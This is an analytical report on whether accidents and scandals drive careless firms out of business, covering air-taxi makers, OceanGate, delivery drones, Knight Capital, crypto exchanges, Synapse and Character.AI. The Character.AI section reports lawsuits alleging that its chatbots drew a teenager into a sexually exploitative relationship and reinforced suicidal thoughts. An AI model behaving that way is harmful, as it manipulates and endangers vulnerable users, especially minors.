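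Volocopter, based in Bruchsal, had hoped to carry passengers at the 2024 Paris Olympics but did not get its aircraft certified in time. It filed for insolvency in December 2024 after failing to find new investors. In March 2025 Diamond, an aircraft maker owned by the Chinese group Wanfeng, bought the business and continued the program.

Of the four companies, the two that had crashes are still in business and the other two went bankrupt, though four companies are too few to estimate a rate. Investors' willingness to fund years of further development explains these outcomes better than the accidents do.

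### OceanGate and the death of its founder

OceanGate, based in Washington State, charged up to $250,000 for a dive to the wreck of the *Titanic* in a small submersible called the Titan. On June 18, 2023, the Titan imploded on the way down, killing all five people inside, including Stockton Rush, the company's founder and chief executive, who was piloting. On July 6, 18 days later, OceanGate announced that it had suspended all operations, and it never resumed them. This was by far the fastest exit in any of the industries considered here.

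The evidence that OceanGate was reckless is even stronger than the evidence against Uber. In January 2018 its director of marine operations, David Lochridge, gave Rush a written list of safety problems, including doubts about the carbon fiber hull. OceanGate fired him, then sued him after he complained to a federal agency that protects whistleblowers. Two months after his warning, more than three dozen specialists signed a letter urging Rush to have an independent organization certify the Titan. Other builders routinely did this, including Triton Submarines, whose certified vessel repeatedly reached the deepest point in the ocean in 2019. OceanGate instead published an essay arguing that certification would slow innovation.

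The Titan's first hull cracked in 2019, and OceanGate replaced it. In July 2022, people aboard heard a loud bang as the Titan returned to the surface, and its sensors recorded a change in the hull. OceanGate kept diving without finding out what had happened. The US Coast Guard concluded in 2025 that the deaths were preventable and that the company had silenced staff by threatening to fire them. Coast Guard investigators would have recommended that prosecutors consider charging Rush if he had lived.

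Rush's death is an obvious explanation for how quickly OceanGate closed. He ran the company, shaped the design, flew many of the dives and raised much of the money. A surviving founder often keeps a company going, as Branson did after the SpaceShipTwo accident. Rush had already built a second hull after the first one cracked, so he might well have tried to build a third had he survived.

But besides its founder, Stockton Rush, OceanGate lost the Titan, its only vessel able to reach the *Titanic*, and the dead included three customers and a well-known *Titanic* expert. The company was already short of money. A former engineering director testified that it had asked employees to go without pay for a time. With no insurer or partner obliged to rebuild the Titan, OceanGate would probably have closed even if Rush had stayed ashore that day. He might, however, have kept it open for a year while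 he looked for investors and fought prosecutors and lawsuits, so his death is most likely why it closed within weeks.

OceanGate is the best example so far of an accident removing a reckless firm, but it gives little reason to rely on the market. In the more than five years between Lochridge's warning and the implosion, customers kept buying tickets, and the employee best placed to object had lost his job. Deterrence also failed. Rush was risking his own life on every dive he piloted, so the prospect of losing his company was unlikely to make him more careful.

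### Matternet's crashes in Switzerland

Matternet, a California start-up, makes drones that carry blood samples and other medical supplies. Swiss Post was flying them between hospitals and laboratories when one came down in Lake Zurich under its parachute in January 2019. On May 9 the line to another drone's parachute broke, and the drone crashed in woods in Zurich, about 50 meters from a group of small children. Neither accident hurt anyone.

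Swiss Post suspended the flights and had outside experts review the system. It also asked for specific changes, including a second parachute line, metal reinforcement for both lines and a shriller warning whistle. Ordinary consumers could not have done this, but Swiss Post was a large customer that could inspect the drones, and its name was on them, so it had the knowledge and the motive to insist on repairs.

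Matternet kept its other business after the crashes. Less than five months after the second, the FAA approved the delivery company UPS as a drone airline, and UPS used Matternet's aircraft. In 2022 Swiss Post handed its drone service over to Matternet. That September Matternet's drone became the first delivery drone to receive an FAA type certificate, the agency's approval of an aircraft's design. Matternet still depended on investors, but it survived two crashes in four months and learned from them, partly because a customer stayed and demanded changes.

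### Amazon's crashes, pauses and restarts

Amazon has had many more accidents, and it can afford to replace almost any number of drones. Federal records obtained for *Amazon drone deliveries nearly ready for prime time* (Banse and Sierra, 2022) show that an Amazon drone crashed almost every month between May 2021 and February 2022 at a test range in Pendleton, Oregon. Current and former employees told Bloomberg that Amazon was putting speed ahead of safety. Amazon replied that it tested its drones "to their limits and beyond" at a closed site, and that the crashes involved a model it had since retired.

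Amazon's defense is reasonable because a test range is the right place for a drone to crash. The range's manager was less convincing when he called the crashes "a drop in the ocean" and suggested that it would take a significant number of incidents to reach a rate of even 0.1%. He expected 15,000 to 17,000 flights in 2022, more than double the number in 2021, so there were at most about 8,000 flights in 2021, and eight crashes would have been enough to reach that rate.

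Amazon began delivering to customers by drone in December 2022 and introduced its current model, the MK30, in November 2024. In tests the following month, two MK30s shut off their propellers more than 200 feet up and fell because their sensors misread rain as the ground. A software update had made the sensors more sensitive to rain, according to DroneXL's *Amazon Resumes Drone Deliveries Days After Tolleson Crane Crash and Fire* (2025). Bloomberg reported that Amazon had also left out a backup used on its earlier model, switches that detected contact with the ground. Dropping that safeguard is better evidence of carelessness than the number of crashes.

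In January 2025 Amazon voluntarily paused drone deliveries for about two months, before anyone had been hurt. It said that dust in Arizona was interfering with the drones' sensors and that no customer delivery had involved a safety incident (Digital Commerce 360, 2025).

Later interruptions were much shorter. On October 1, 2025, two Amazon drones flew into the same crane in Tolleson, Arizona. The company planned to resume deliveries there two days later, according to Skores in *Amazon resumes drone delivery after two of its aircraft crashed into crane*. In November a drone clipped an internet cable in Waco, Texas. The FAA looked into it, but the NTSB considered it too minor to investigate, as FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas* reported. Early in 2026 another drone crashed into an apartment building in the Dallas suburb of Richardson.

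On November 20, 2026, an Amazon drone delivered a bottle of shampoo in suburban Detroit, then hit a fiber-optic cable as it took off and lost a propeller. The customer had noticed that the drone was underneath the cable, according to Kimmins (2026) in *Amazon Drone's Attempt to Deliver Shampoo Goes Horribly Wrong*. The drone crashed onto a garage, and the FAA opened an investigation (Betz, 2026, *Amazon delivery drone crashes onto garage after hitting cable*). A year after the accident in Waco, Amazon's drones still could not reliably avoid a cable above a backyard.

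None of this has slowed Amazon's expansion. In August 2026 it planned to serve nearly 500 US cities and towns by the end of the year, six times as many as it served then, according to *Amazon Prime Air drone delivery is expanding to nearly 500 US cities* (Greenawalt, 2026), on the company's own website. It had delivered hundreds of thousands of packages by drone since January, so the known crashes are rare relative to the number of deliveries. Tolleson, Waco and Richardson were all still on its list of sites.

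Amazon closed its longest-running drone delivery site, in College Station, Texas, in August 2025 after residents complained about noise and loss of privacy. It also paused its plans in Connecticut after officials asked about noise, wildlife and public involvement, according to *Amazon Pauses Connecticut Drone Delivery Plan* (Ryan, 2026). Local objections to everyday nuisances seem to have influenced where Amazon flies more than its crashes have, probably because far more people hear the drones than see one crash.

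### GoPro's Karma

GoPro, which makes small video cameras, began selling a camera drone called the Karma on October 23, 2016. Sixteen days later, it recalled all of the roughly 2,500 it had sold because some had lost power in the air when the battery slipped out of place. GoPro reported no injuries. It put the drone back on sale in February 2017 with a better battery latch.

GoPro left the drone business in January 2018, 14 months after the recall, and cut more than 250 jobs across the company. It cited thin profit margins, strong competition and the prospect of stricter regulation in Europe and the United States. These reasons are believable, since the Chinese manufacturer DJI had announced the Mavic Pro, a smaller, more capable drone, about a month before the Karma went on sale, and GoPro had lost $419 million in 2016. The recall kept the Karma out of stores over its first Christmas, which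 must have made DJI's lead harder to overcome. But GoPro had fixed the fault and sold the drone for most of another year, so the recall was probably a minor cause of the exit.

### Rich parents and the next funding round

A parent company's money can keep a unit in business whether or not the unit is careful. Amazon could easily afford to pay its drone staff through a two-month pause. Branson's group supported Virgin Galactic through years without a passenger flight. But Virgin Galactic sold shares to the public in 2019, and in 2023 Branson said his group would not invest more. The company now depends on outside investors, as most air taxi companies do.

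A start-up living from one funding round to the next has to reach a result that will impress investors before its cash runs out. After an accident, it survives without emergency money only if

cash ÷ monthly spending > months to the next result + months of delay

Suppose a company has $120 million, spends $10 million a month and is eight months from its first piloted flight. It can survive a crash that delays the flight by three months but not one that delays it by five. If the same crash had happened soon after a funding round, when the company had $240 million, it could have survived even a year's delay. Joby had raised enough money the summer before its crash to give it years to recover.

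Dependence on investors therefore makes an accident more dangerous to a company, but it does little to ensure that the companies driven out are the reckless ones. A company's survival may depend more on how recently it raised money than on who was at fault. Investors can correct for this by rescuing careful companies and abandoning reckless ones, but only if they can tell them apart. Toyota and Delta, which have their own engineers, were better placed than most investors to judge Joby.

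### What certification did before customers came aboard

Joby and Vertical both had aircraft crash before they could carry paying passengers. A company that wants to carry passengers routinely in a new aircraft must first obtain a type certificate. It agrees with the regulator on the safety requirements and how to prove that the design meets them, then does the tests and analysis. Near the end of the FAA's process, FAA pilots fly the aircraft. Joby expects to spend the first half of 2027 on FAA pilot training and more company flights before that stage, and has not announced a date for its certificate. Europe's standard for air taxis over cities allows at most one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, the same target as for airliners. No company could demonstrate that through test flights alone, so it must also analyze each way the aircraft could fail.

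Regulators also restrict flying during development, which helps explain why the riskiest tests took place away from the public. Joby and Vertical each lost a prototype after propeller blades came off. If companies had been allowed to sell rides before fixing problems, similar faults might have killed passengers.

Spaceplanes and submersibles had much weaker checks. US law lets the FAA regulate private spaceships to protect people on the ground, but until 2028 it largely bars the agency from setting safety rules to protect passengers, who sign a statement that they understand the risk. In September 2021 the FAA grounded Virgin Galactic for about four weeks because the flight carrying Branson had strayed outside its assigned airspace. OceanGate avoided even this oversight by diving in international waters and calling its customers "mission specialists." OceanGate was the only one of these companies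 whose product killed a paying customer.

The comparison makes certification look somewhat better than it should, since air taxis have carried too few passengers to show how safe they will be. Certification also makes every company spend heavily for years before it earns anything, which may have contributed to the failures of Lilium and Volocopter. Regulators had not found either company to be reckless. Certification keeps dangerous aircraft away from customers by rejecting the design, whether or not the company survives.

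Delivery drones have had an easier route. Amazon began its service under an exemption from the usual certificate, and the FAA's proposed Part 108 rule would let companies fly many more drones, using automated systems instead of human observers to avoid obstacles. Aviation Week's *Amazon Crash Focuses Attention On Drone Delivery Expansion Plans* reports that companies are already expanding in anticipation. The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association, which represents private pilots, has pointed to Amazon's crashes in arguing against the proposal, according to Daleo in *Amazon Drone Suffers Another Crash in Texas*. If the FAA tightens the rule in response, the change will affect every delivery company, including those with better safety records than Amazon's.

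## Trading firms, crypto exchanges and payment start-ups after large losses

A financial firm can lose the money it needs to operate, so it may go out of business before any customer, court or regulator decides whether it was careless. Airlines, by contrast, are insured, so a crash does not usually cost them much of their capital.

A firm that loses its own money pays for its mistake immediately, much as it would under strict liability, but one that loses its customers' money may be able to hide the loss and keep taking deposits for years.

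### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital handled about 10 percent of all trading in listed US shares and made a pre-tax profit of $187 million in 2011. On August 1, 2012, its software bought and sold shares by mistake for 45 minutes, and Knight lost more than $460 million closing the resulting positions. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, traces the fault back nine years.

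In 2003 Knight stopped using a trading feature called Power Peg but left its code on the servers. A counter had stopped the feature from sending more orders to the market once it had filled the customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not test whether Power Peg still worked.

In late July 2012 Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange program for small investors. The new code reused a switch that had once turned on an old function called Power Peg, which Knight meant to delete at the same time. A technician updated only seven of the eight servers. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to check the work.

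From about 8:01 a.m. on August 1, an internal system sent staff 97 emails with the error message "Power Peg disabled." Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30. Orders for the new program then reached the eighth server and switched on Power Peg. Power Peg had no working counter, so it kept trading on orders that Knight had already filled. It turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades, leaving Knight holding about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and owing about $3.15 billion of others that it had sold without owning.

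Senior staff could see shares accumulating in an account with a $2 million limit, but exceeding the limit did not stop the trading. In one attempt to fix the problem, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which started Power Peg on those too.

The order contains good evidence of carelessness, some of it from before the accident, but nothing that suggests fraud. Since July 2011 an SEC rule had required brokers to have controls that block mistaken orders. That October, Knight left test data in a live system and lost nearly $7.5 million. It fixed that system without asking whether others could fail in a similar way. Other groups at Knight had written procedures for installing software, so the company knew how to be more careful. The order does not compare Knight with its competitors, so it is unclear how unusual these failings were.

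The size of Knight's loss also depended on luck. The firm lost about $10 million a minute during the mistaken trading. If it had disconnected the software after five minutes, the same carelessness might have cost around $50 million, which it could have paid from a year's profit.

### The rescue and the merger

A JP Morgan analyst quoted in Arab News' *Knight Capital gets $400 million rescue* put the loss at about 30 percent of shareholders' equity, so Knight still had most of its capital on paper. But it relied on short-term funding, and Knight Capital Group (2012) told the stock exchange that this money might disappear as customers and trading partners lost confidence. Doubt that Knight could pay for its trades was enough reason for them to leave, whatever they thought of its software.

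On August 6, before the market opened, six firms invested $400 million for about 73 percent of Knight. They included the investment bank Jefferies, the trading firm GETCO and the retail broker TD Ameritrade (Knight Capital Group, 2012). The exchange let Knight skip the usual shareholder vote because the delay might have caused the company to fail. Knight acknowledged in its *Form 10-K* that some clients had left or sent fewer orders, but the firm kept trading.

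Knight agreed to merge with GETCO in December 2012, and they completed the deal on July 1, 2013, eleven months after the accident (KCG Holdings, *Knight Capital Group And GETCO Complete Merger*, 2013). Most shareholders chose to take $3.75 a share in cash (Finextra, *Getco takeover of Knight Capital wins regulatory approval*, 2013). The investors who rescued Knight had bought in at $1.50 a share, but the old owners had lost almost two-thirds of their money, since the shares had closed above $10 the day before the accident.

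Knight's carelessness therefore cost its owners heavily, even without a court or regulator making them pay. But the business stayed in the market. After the merger, both companies' units at the New York Stock Exchange traded through Knight Capital Americas, the broker that had made the mistaken trades (GETCO and Knight Capital Group, 2013). Virtu Financial later bought the combined company for about $1.4 billion (Virtu Financial, 2017).

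The regulator acted last, in October 2013. Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty, less than 3 percent of its earlier loss, and to have an outside consultant review its software controls. The SEC (2013) described the case as its first enforcement of the 2011 rule.

By then Goldman Sachs had made a similar mistake. In August 2013 it sent out thousands of mispriced options orders. It could have lost as much as $500 million, but the exchanges canceled or repriced most of the trades, and it lost about $38 million. By contrast, the New York Stock Exchange had canceled trades in only six stocks after Knight's error.

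### How often breaches close crypto exchanges

Crypto exchanges let people trade ordinary money for Bitcoin and other digital currencies. Most also hold their customers' coins, as a bank holds deposits. Nobody can reverse a Bitcoin payment, so stolen coins are hard to recover. There have been enough exchanges and thefts to compare closures among exchanges that suffered a theft with closures among those that didn't.

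In *Beware the Middleman* (2013), Moore and Christin studied 40 Bitcoin exchanges, 18 of which had closed. Five of the nine exchanges with a known security breach had closed, compared with 13 of the other 31. They estimated that a breach more than doubled the risk of closing, but there were so few breaches that chance could explain the difference. They had stronger evidence that larger exchanges were less likely to close. Each doubling of an exchange's trading volume was associated with a 16 percent lower risk of closing.

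Busier exchanges were also more likely to suffer a breach. For an exchange that had been open for a year, the estimated chance of having been breached was 20 percent if it handled 275 bitcoins a day and 70 percent if it handled 5,570. Exchanges with many customers were more likely to survive, but they were also the ones thieves most wanted to rob. Mt. Gox, by far the busiest, had about half the normal risk of closing according to the model, but it collapsed a year later.

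Moore, Christin and Szurdi (2016), in *Revisiting the Risks of Bitcoin Currency Exchange Closure*, extended the study to 80 exchanges, 38 of which had closed by March 2015. They counted a breach whenever customers lost money through the operator's negligence or misconduct. They list 26 breached exchanges, although they report 25 in their summary. Of the 26, 15 closed (58 percent), compared with 23 of the other 54 (43 percent). If the breached exchanges had closed at the same rate as the rest, about 11 would have closed anyway, so breaches may explain only about four of the 38 closures. That estimate could be too low, because breached exchanges tended to be busier and should otherwise have closed less often.

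The effect of a breach is much clearer over a few months than over an exchange's whole life. Moore and colleagues estimated the probability p that an exchange would close in a given quarter as

log(p / (1 − p)) = −1.09 + 2.60 × breach − 0.12 × log₂(daily volume) − 0.09 × time

Here breach is 1 if the exchange had a breach in that quarter and 0 otherwise, and time is the number of quarters since mid-2010. A breach multiplied the odds of closing by about 13 (e to the power 2.60), while each doubling of volume cut them by about 12 percent. Exchanges closed in 10 of the 27 quarters in which they had a breach (37 percent) and in 28 of the 520 in which they did not (5 percent).

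The study by Moore and colleagues is the best statistical evidence so far that an accident can quickly remove a firm, but it has a serious weakness. Its definition of a breach includes thefts by the exchanges' own operators, who close the exchange as part of their plan and are not punished by the closure. Moore and colleagues could not separate these thefts from hacks or honest mistakes, such as the server restart in which the Polish exchange Bitomat reportedly lost 17,000 bitcoins.

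Competition mattered about as much as breaches did. Exchanges that dealt mainly in currencies offered by at most one rival had 91 percent lower odds of closing. Two-factor authentication, a basic protection for customers' accounts, made no clear difference after controlling for trading volume and breaches.

Mukherjee and Moore examined 822 exchanges in *Cryptocurrency Exchange Closure Revisited (Again)* and found that 327, or 40 percent, had closed by the end of 2022. Only 32 of the 822 had a known breach, so these exchanges made up less than a tenth of the closures. Exchanges that had ever been breached had 2.3 times the odds of closing, but the evidence for this was weak, and their lifespans were not clearly shorter. The earlier figure of 13 times covers only the quarter of the breach, so the lower figure does not necessarily mean that breaches had become less dangerous.

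Other features predicted closure better. Exchanges that did not handle ordinary money had about 60 percent higher odds of closing. *The crypto collapse chronicles* (Sapkota, 2025) found that 366 of 845 exchanges had failed by February 2023, and that failure was more common among those that charged high withdrawal fees or offered few currencies.

*Crypto-exchanges and Credit Risk*, by Fantazzini and Calabrese, gives more support to the idea that the market selects against careless exchanges. It covers 144 exchanges between 2018 and 2021 and finds that cybersecurity grades were among the main predictors of closure. These grades measure how careful an exchange is, whether or not it has suffered a theft. However, well-funded exchanges can more easily afford good security, so funding may explain both the grades and the survival.

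### Why some exchanges survived enormous thefts

The size of a loss does not determine whether an exchange collapses.

| Exchange | Loss | Main cause | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mt. Gox, 2014 | About 850,000 bitcoins, worth over $450 million; it later found 200,000 | Theft over several years | Bankruptcy |
| Coincheck, 2018 | About $530 million | Theft from one online wallet | Repaid customers and continued under a new owner |
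| FTX, 2022 | About $8 billion | Fraud by its managers | Bankruptcy |
| Bybit, 2025 | About $1.5 billion | Theft through a supplier's software | Covered the loss and continued |

Mt. Gox, a crypto exchange based in Tokyo, was a victim of theft but was also negligent. US prosecutors later alleged that hackers began stealing its coins in September 2011. The exchange stayed open until February 2014, so new customers kept depositing money for more than two years after the thefts began. In 2019 a Tokyo court convicted its chief executive, Mark Karpelès, of falsifying data but acquitted him of embezzlement.

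FTX collapsed because of fraud, not an accident. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had let his own trading firm, Alameda Research, use customers' deposits. In early November 2022 a news site published details of Alameda's weak finances, customers rushed to withdraw, and FTX filed for bankruptcy nine days later. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud in 2023, and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison. Once customers had the information, they quickly drove out a firm that deserved to fail. Until then they had trusted FTX with billions of dollars, and its famous investors had not noticed the fraud either.

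Coincheck, another Tokyo exchange, was more clearly reckless than Bybit. It kept all of its customers' NEM, a digital currency, in a single wallet connected to the internet. It had not set the wallet to require several approvals for a payment, a protection that NEM's developers recommended. But Coincheck had made large profits during the Bitcoin boom of 2017, so it could use its own funds to compensate some 260,000 customers for their losses, at a cost of about 46 billion yen (over $400 million). Japan's financial regulator ordered it to improve but let it stay open. The online broker Monex bought it in April 2018 for only 3.6 billion yen, and it received a full license in January 2019.

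Bybit, an exchange based in Dubai, suffered the largest crypto theft on record in February 2025. Hackers, whom the FBI linked to North Korea, tampered with wallet software made by another company, Safe, so that Bybit's staff approved what looked like a routine transfer. Bybit could have checked the transfer independently, but the break-in began at Safe, so the evidence of recklessness is weaker than for Coincheck. Bybit met billions of dollars in customer withdrawals over the next few days. It replaced the stolen coins within three days, partly with loans from other exchanges and large investors.

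Coincheck and Bybit survived because they had or could borrow enough money before their customers left. Bitfinex, a Hong Kong exchange, survived a $68 million theft in 2016 at less cost to itself. Moore and colleagues note that it spread the loss across all its users. An exchange that can do this is like a judgment-proof firm, because other people pay for its mistake.

### Synapse's missing customer money

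Synapse was a San Francisco company that connected financial apps to banks. Many apps that offer savings accounts have no banking license, so Synapse placed their customers' money with partner banks and kept records of who owned it. It opened accounts for about 100 such companies and their customers, according to McWilliams (2024), Synapse's bankruptcy trustee.

Synapse filed for bankruptcy on April 22, 2024, hoping to sell its business for $9.7 million (McWilliams, 2024). The sale fell through, and in May the banks holding customers' money lost access to Synapse's records. More than 100,000 people could not get at their savings. NBC Los Angeles reported that customers had balances of $265 million but the banks held only $180 million for them.

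Synapse closed after losing a major customer and falling out with Evolve, its main partner bank, not because of a single accident. Its closure caused much of the harm, because nobody else could easily match the money to its owners. Even the deposits the banks held took months to distribute. But McWilliams, the trustee, concluded that some of the money was missing before the bankruptcy, according to PYMNTS's *Synapse Bankruptcy Trustee Seeks Chapter 7 or Dismissal*. She put the shortfall at $65 million to $95 million and had no budget to find out what had caused it.

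The clearest charge against Synapse is negligence. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US regulator, accused it of failing to keep adequate records. Synapse and Evolve have blamed each other. Crowdfund Insider's *CFPB Allocates $46M to Victims of Synapse Fintech Collapse* also mentions a criminal investigation, but the missing money does not prove theft.

Customers bore the loss first. One man told Bloomberg Law (*CFPB Payments to Synapse Victims Clouded by Questions Over Fund*, 2025) that he could not recover about $53,000 he had deposited during his wife's health emergency. Deposit insurance did not help because it covers bank failures, and no bank had failed.

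In 2025 the CFPB obtained a $1 penalty against Synapse, which let it compensate the victims from a fund of penalties paid by unrelated companies, as the CFPB's *Synapse Financial Technologies, Inc* explains. It set aside $46.2 million, according to American Banker's *CFPB to refund $46 million to Synapse victims*. That is between half and roughly three-quarters of the $60 million to $90 million that the CFPB believed was missing. Without this money, customers would probably have recovered nothing more from the bankruptcy, Banking Dive reported.

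Synapse's partner banks fared better. Evolve Bank & Trust hired consultants to work out what it owed and began paying customers, but acknowledged in its *Update on Ledger Reconciliation and Release of End User Funds* (2024) that customers had "only a partial answer" about where their money was. In June 2024 the Federal Reserve ordered Evolve to supervise its financial app partners more closely. The Federal Reserve said the order was independent of Synapse's bankruptcy, so it is useful evidence that Evolve had been careless. Evolve stayed in business, and Synapse's founder, Sankaet Pathak, started a company that makes humanoid robots and had raised $11 million for it by August 2024.

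### Whether the remaining firms became safer

Breaches of crypto exchanges at first became more common after many exchanges closed, the opposite of what we would expect if the closures had removed the careless ones. In Moore and colleagues' data, the yearly chance that an exchange would close peaked at about 40 percent in 2012, while the chance of a breach peaked at about 30 percent in the winter of 2013–14. The price of Bitcoin had soared in the meantime, which made every exchange more attractive to thieves, so the surviving exchanges may have improved their security, but not enough to offset the added threat.

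Later losses grew in dollars but shrank relative to the market. Chainalysis, a company that traces crypto payments, estimated total thefts at $2.2 billion in 2024 and $3.4 billion in 2025, including thefts from individuals and from services other than exchanges. The Bybit theft made up nearly half of the 2025 figure. But the coins missing from Mt. Gox were about 7 percent of all bitcoins in existence, while Bybit's loss was about 0.05 percent of the total value of digital currencies at the time.

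Learning and regulation probably explain more of this improvement than closures do. Exchanges moved most of their coins to offline wallets, and Japan made this compulsory after the Coincheck theft. Coincheck stayed in business and had to meet the stricter standards itself.

The rules did not prevent every large theft. In May 2024 DMM Bitcoin, a licensed Japanese exchange, lost about $300 million. That December the exchange announced that it would close and move customers' accounts to a competitor. Its exit was slower than FTX's but did far less harm, because its parent group had already supplied the money to cover customers' losses.

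Knight's successors faced tighter supervision too, but Goldman still made a similar error after seeing a competitor nearly fail. In September 2024, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation proposed that banks holding money for customers of companies like Synapse keep daily records of which customers own it. This would protect customers even if such a company failed.

Crypto exchanges continue to close, but the number of closures does not rise and fall with thefts. *Crypto Exchange Closures* (2026), a blog post by the wallet software company CoinsDo, cites a count of nine exchanges that had announced or completed a shutdown in 2026 by about the end of July. That was the lowest yearly total in at least eight years, although the year was not over, and the largest theft on record had happened the year before.

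## Character.AI: from lawsuits over teenage deaths to bankruptcy

Character.AI, a chatbot company, filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, almost two years after a mother sued it over her son's suicide. Of all AI companies, it most closely fits the pattern the claim predicts, in which a firm causes serious harm and then leaves the market. But it was also losing millions of dollars a month and would probably have run out of money even without the lawsuits.

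### From the first lawsuit to the limits on minors

Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, two former Google researchers, founded Character.AI in 2021. Its app lets people chat with bots modeled on celebrities and fictional characters, or create their own. CNN's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026) explains that the bots often describe their own gestures and facial expressions, which makes them seem more human. In 2023 investors put $150 million into the company at a valuation of $1 billion.

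Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with Character.AI's bots. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued that October. She alleged that a bot had drawn him into a sexually exploitative relationship and reinforced his suicidal thoughts, according to *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* (Jones, 2026).

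In August 2024, between the death and the lawsuit, Google hired both founders back and paid a reported $2.7 billion in a deal that also gave it a license to Character.AI's technology. Much of the money went to the company's shareholders. Employees then took over ownership of what remained, a start-up of about 70 people, according to PYMNTS's *Character.AI Explores Sale or New Funding Amid Rising Costs*. By the time Garcia sued, the founders and outside investors had taken their money out, so the company's failure could no longer cost them much. But Garcia also sued Google and the founders, so the deal did not protect them from legal action.

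Other families then sued, accusing the company of exposing their children to sexual content or encouraging suicide, self-harm or violence. One suit concerned Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old in Colorado who died in November 2023, three months before Setzer. Her family did not sue until September 2025. Before then, almost nobody had connected her death to the company, so customers could hardly have punished it.

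In October 2025 Character.AI announced that it would bar users under 18 from open-ended conversations with its bots. It had already added pop-ups directing users to mental health resources. The company called its measures "more conservative than our peers," Giella reported in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*. In January 2026 it agreed to settle five cases, including Garcia's, which ended that October, the month of the bankruptcy.

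### How strong the evidence of recklessness is

Because the company settled, no court decided whether it had been careless with Setzer or the other children. Kentucky's attorney general has alleged that the company failed to get parents' consent for children under 13 and used minors' messages to its bots to improve its models.

The best evidence of recklessness from before the deaths comes from Google. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2023 that Google had refused to release a chatbot that Shazeer and De Freitas built there, citing its safety and fairness standards. The two men left and released a similar product to users as young as 13. Google's refusal shows that a competitor saw risks and held back, but not that anyone had warned the two men about suicide in particular, and Google later paid a great deal for the technology. The case for calling Character.AI reckless is plausible but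 weaker than the case against Uber or OceanGate, whose own staff had described the dangers in writing.

### What the company was spending and earning

In a court application, Character.AI blamed its high costs, "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement." Its chief executive, Colin Adams, gave figures in a separate declaration. The news site 404 Media reported the figures, and Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) summarizes that report.

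| | Amount per month |
|---|---|
| Computing, 2024 | $13.8 million |
| Computing, 2025 | $10 million |
| Computing, January to August 2026 | about $7 million |
| Salaries and benefits, January to August 2026 | about $2.5 million |
| Revenue from all sources, best month | $5.3 million |
| Loss, August 2026 | $8 million to $9 million |

These figures give a rough indication of whether the company would have failed without the lawsuits. If it had faced no legal costs in 2026 and had matched its best month's revenue of $5.3 million every month, it would still have spent about $9.5 million a month on computing and salaries. It would have lost more than $4 million a month, or about $50 million a year, before paying for anything else.

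*Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026) reports that the company reached a similar conclusion, telling the court that legal costs had contributed to its bankruptcy but that the business was unsustainable even without them. The figures support this account, although a company in its position might prefer to blame computing costs rather than the deaths of teenagers.

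The lawsuits could also have hurt the company beyond its legal bills. It must have lost some users and revenue when it shut minors out of open-ended chat, though probably not enough to explain the losses. Minors hold about a tenth of its US accounts, according to the ages people gave when they registered. Many children may have lied about their age, but the company would have needed almost 80 percent more revenue than in its best month just to cover computing and salaries.

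The lawsuits' effect on investors may have mattered more. In 2025 Character.AI was looking for a buyer or "a few hundred million dollars" in new funding at a valuation of more than $1 billion. At its August 2026 rate of loss, $300 million would have lasted almost three years. Computing costs had halved since 2024, so the company might have found a way to break even in that time. If the lawsuits scared investors off, the harm helped drive the company out of the market.

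But investors had many other reasons to stay away. The founders had left, and the company was competing with ChatGPT and Google's Gemini. It had cut costs partly by adapting freely available large models instead of continuing to develop its own, so competitors could copy more of what it had. Disney had demanded that it stop using Disney characters. Many employees quit because they doubted the company would survive. The lawsuits probably brought the bankruptcy forward, perhaps by a year or more, but Character.AI would most likely have had to close or sell itself anyway.

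### What bankruptcy does to the families' claims

Character.AI filed for US Chapter 11 bankruptcy, which lets a company keep operating while it reorganizes or sells itself. The filing automatically halts most lawsuits against the company. Families who have not been paid then generally have to claim a share of its remaining assets alongside its other creditors. They can still ask an ordinary federal court to decide how much a death or injury claim is worth, but a large award does not increase the total amount available to creditors.

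In bankruptcy, lenders with a claim on particular assets are paid first, followed by the costs of the bankruptcy. Suppose $40 million is left for the remaining creditors, who are owed $100 million. A family with a $5 million claim would get $2 million. The company would in effect be judgment-proof for the other $3 million, unless its liability insurance covered it. Character.AI reported more than $50 million in debt, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*.

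Families who have settled may do better, particularly if Google or an insurer pays part of the settlement. The companies did not disclose the terms. Bankruptcy is a bigger problem for families who have not yet sued, or do not yet know what their children were discussing with a bot.

Those families may not be able to recover damages from the new owner either. Character.AI asked to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). The buyer in such a sale is generally not liable for injuries that occurred before it took over, although it is liable for any harm it causes itself. Courts have made exceptions. GM sold its business this way in 2009, but in 2016 an appeals court let some owners of cars with faulty ignition switches sue the new company because the old one had not properly notified them of the sale.

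### What the states demanded of the sale

Users' conversations were among the assets for sale. The state attorneys general, who enforce consumer protection law, objected to selling the chat histories of more than 21 million US accounts, more than 2.1 million of them registered to minors, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (2026). Some users had confided in bots posing as therapists or doctors. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Sale* (2026) reports that the records also include risk scores the company gave to users it had flagged. The company's privacy policy had promised not to sell personal information.

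By late November, 41 states and the District of Columbia had joined the objection. They asked the court to reject the terms of the sale, or at least to exclude children's conversations and other sensitive data. They also argued that nobody could lawfully take over the platform without the safeguards that state laws on consumer protection and companion chatbots require. *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (Hong, 2026) reported that the proposed contract did not require the buyer to keep the existing privacy protections.

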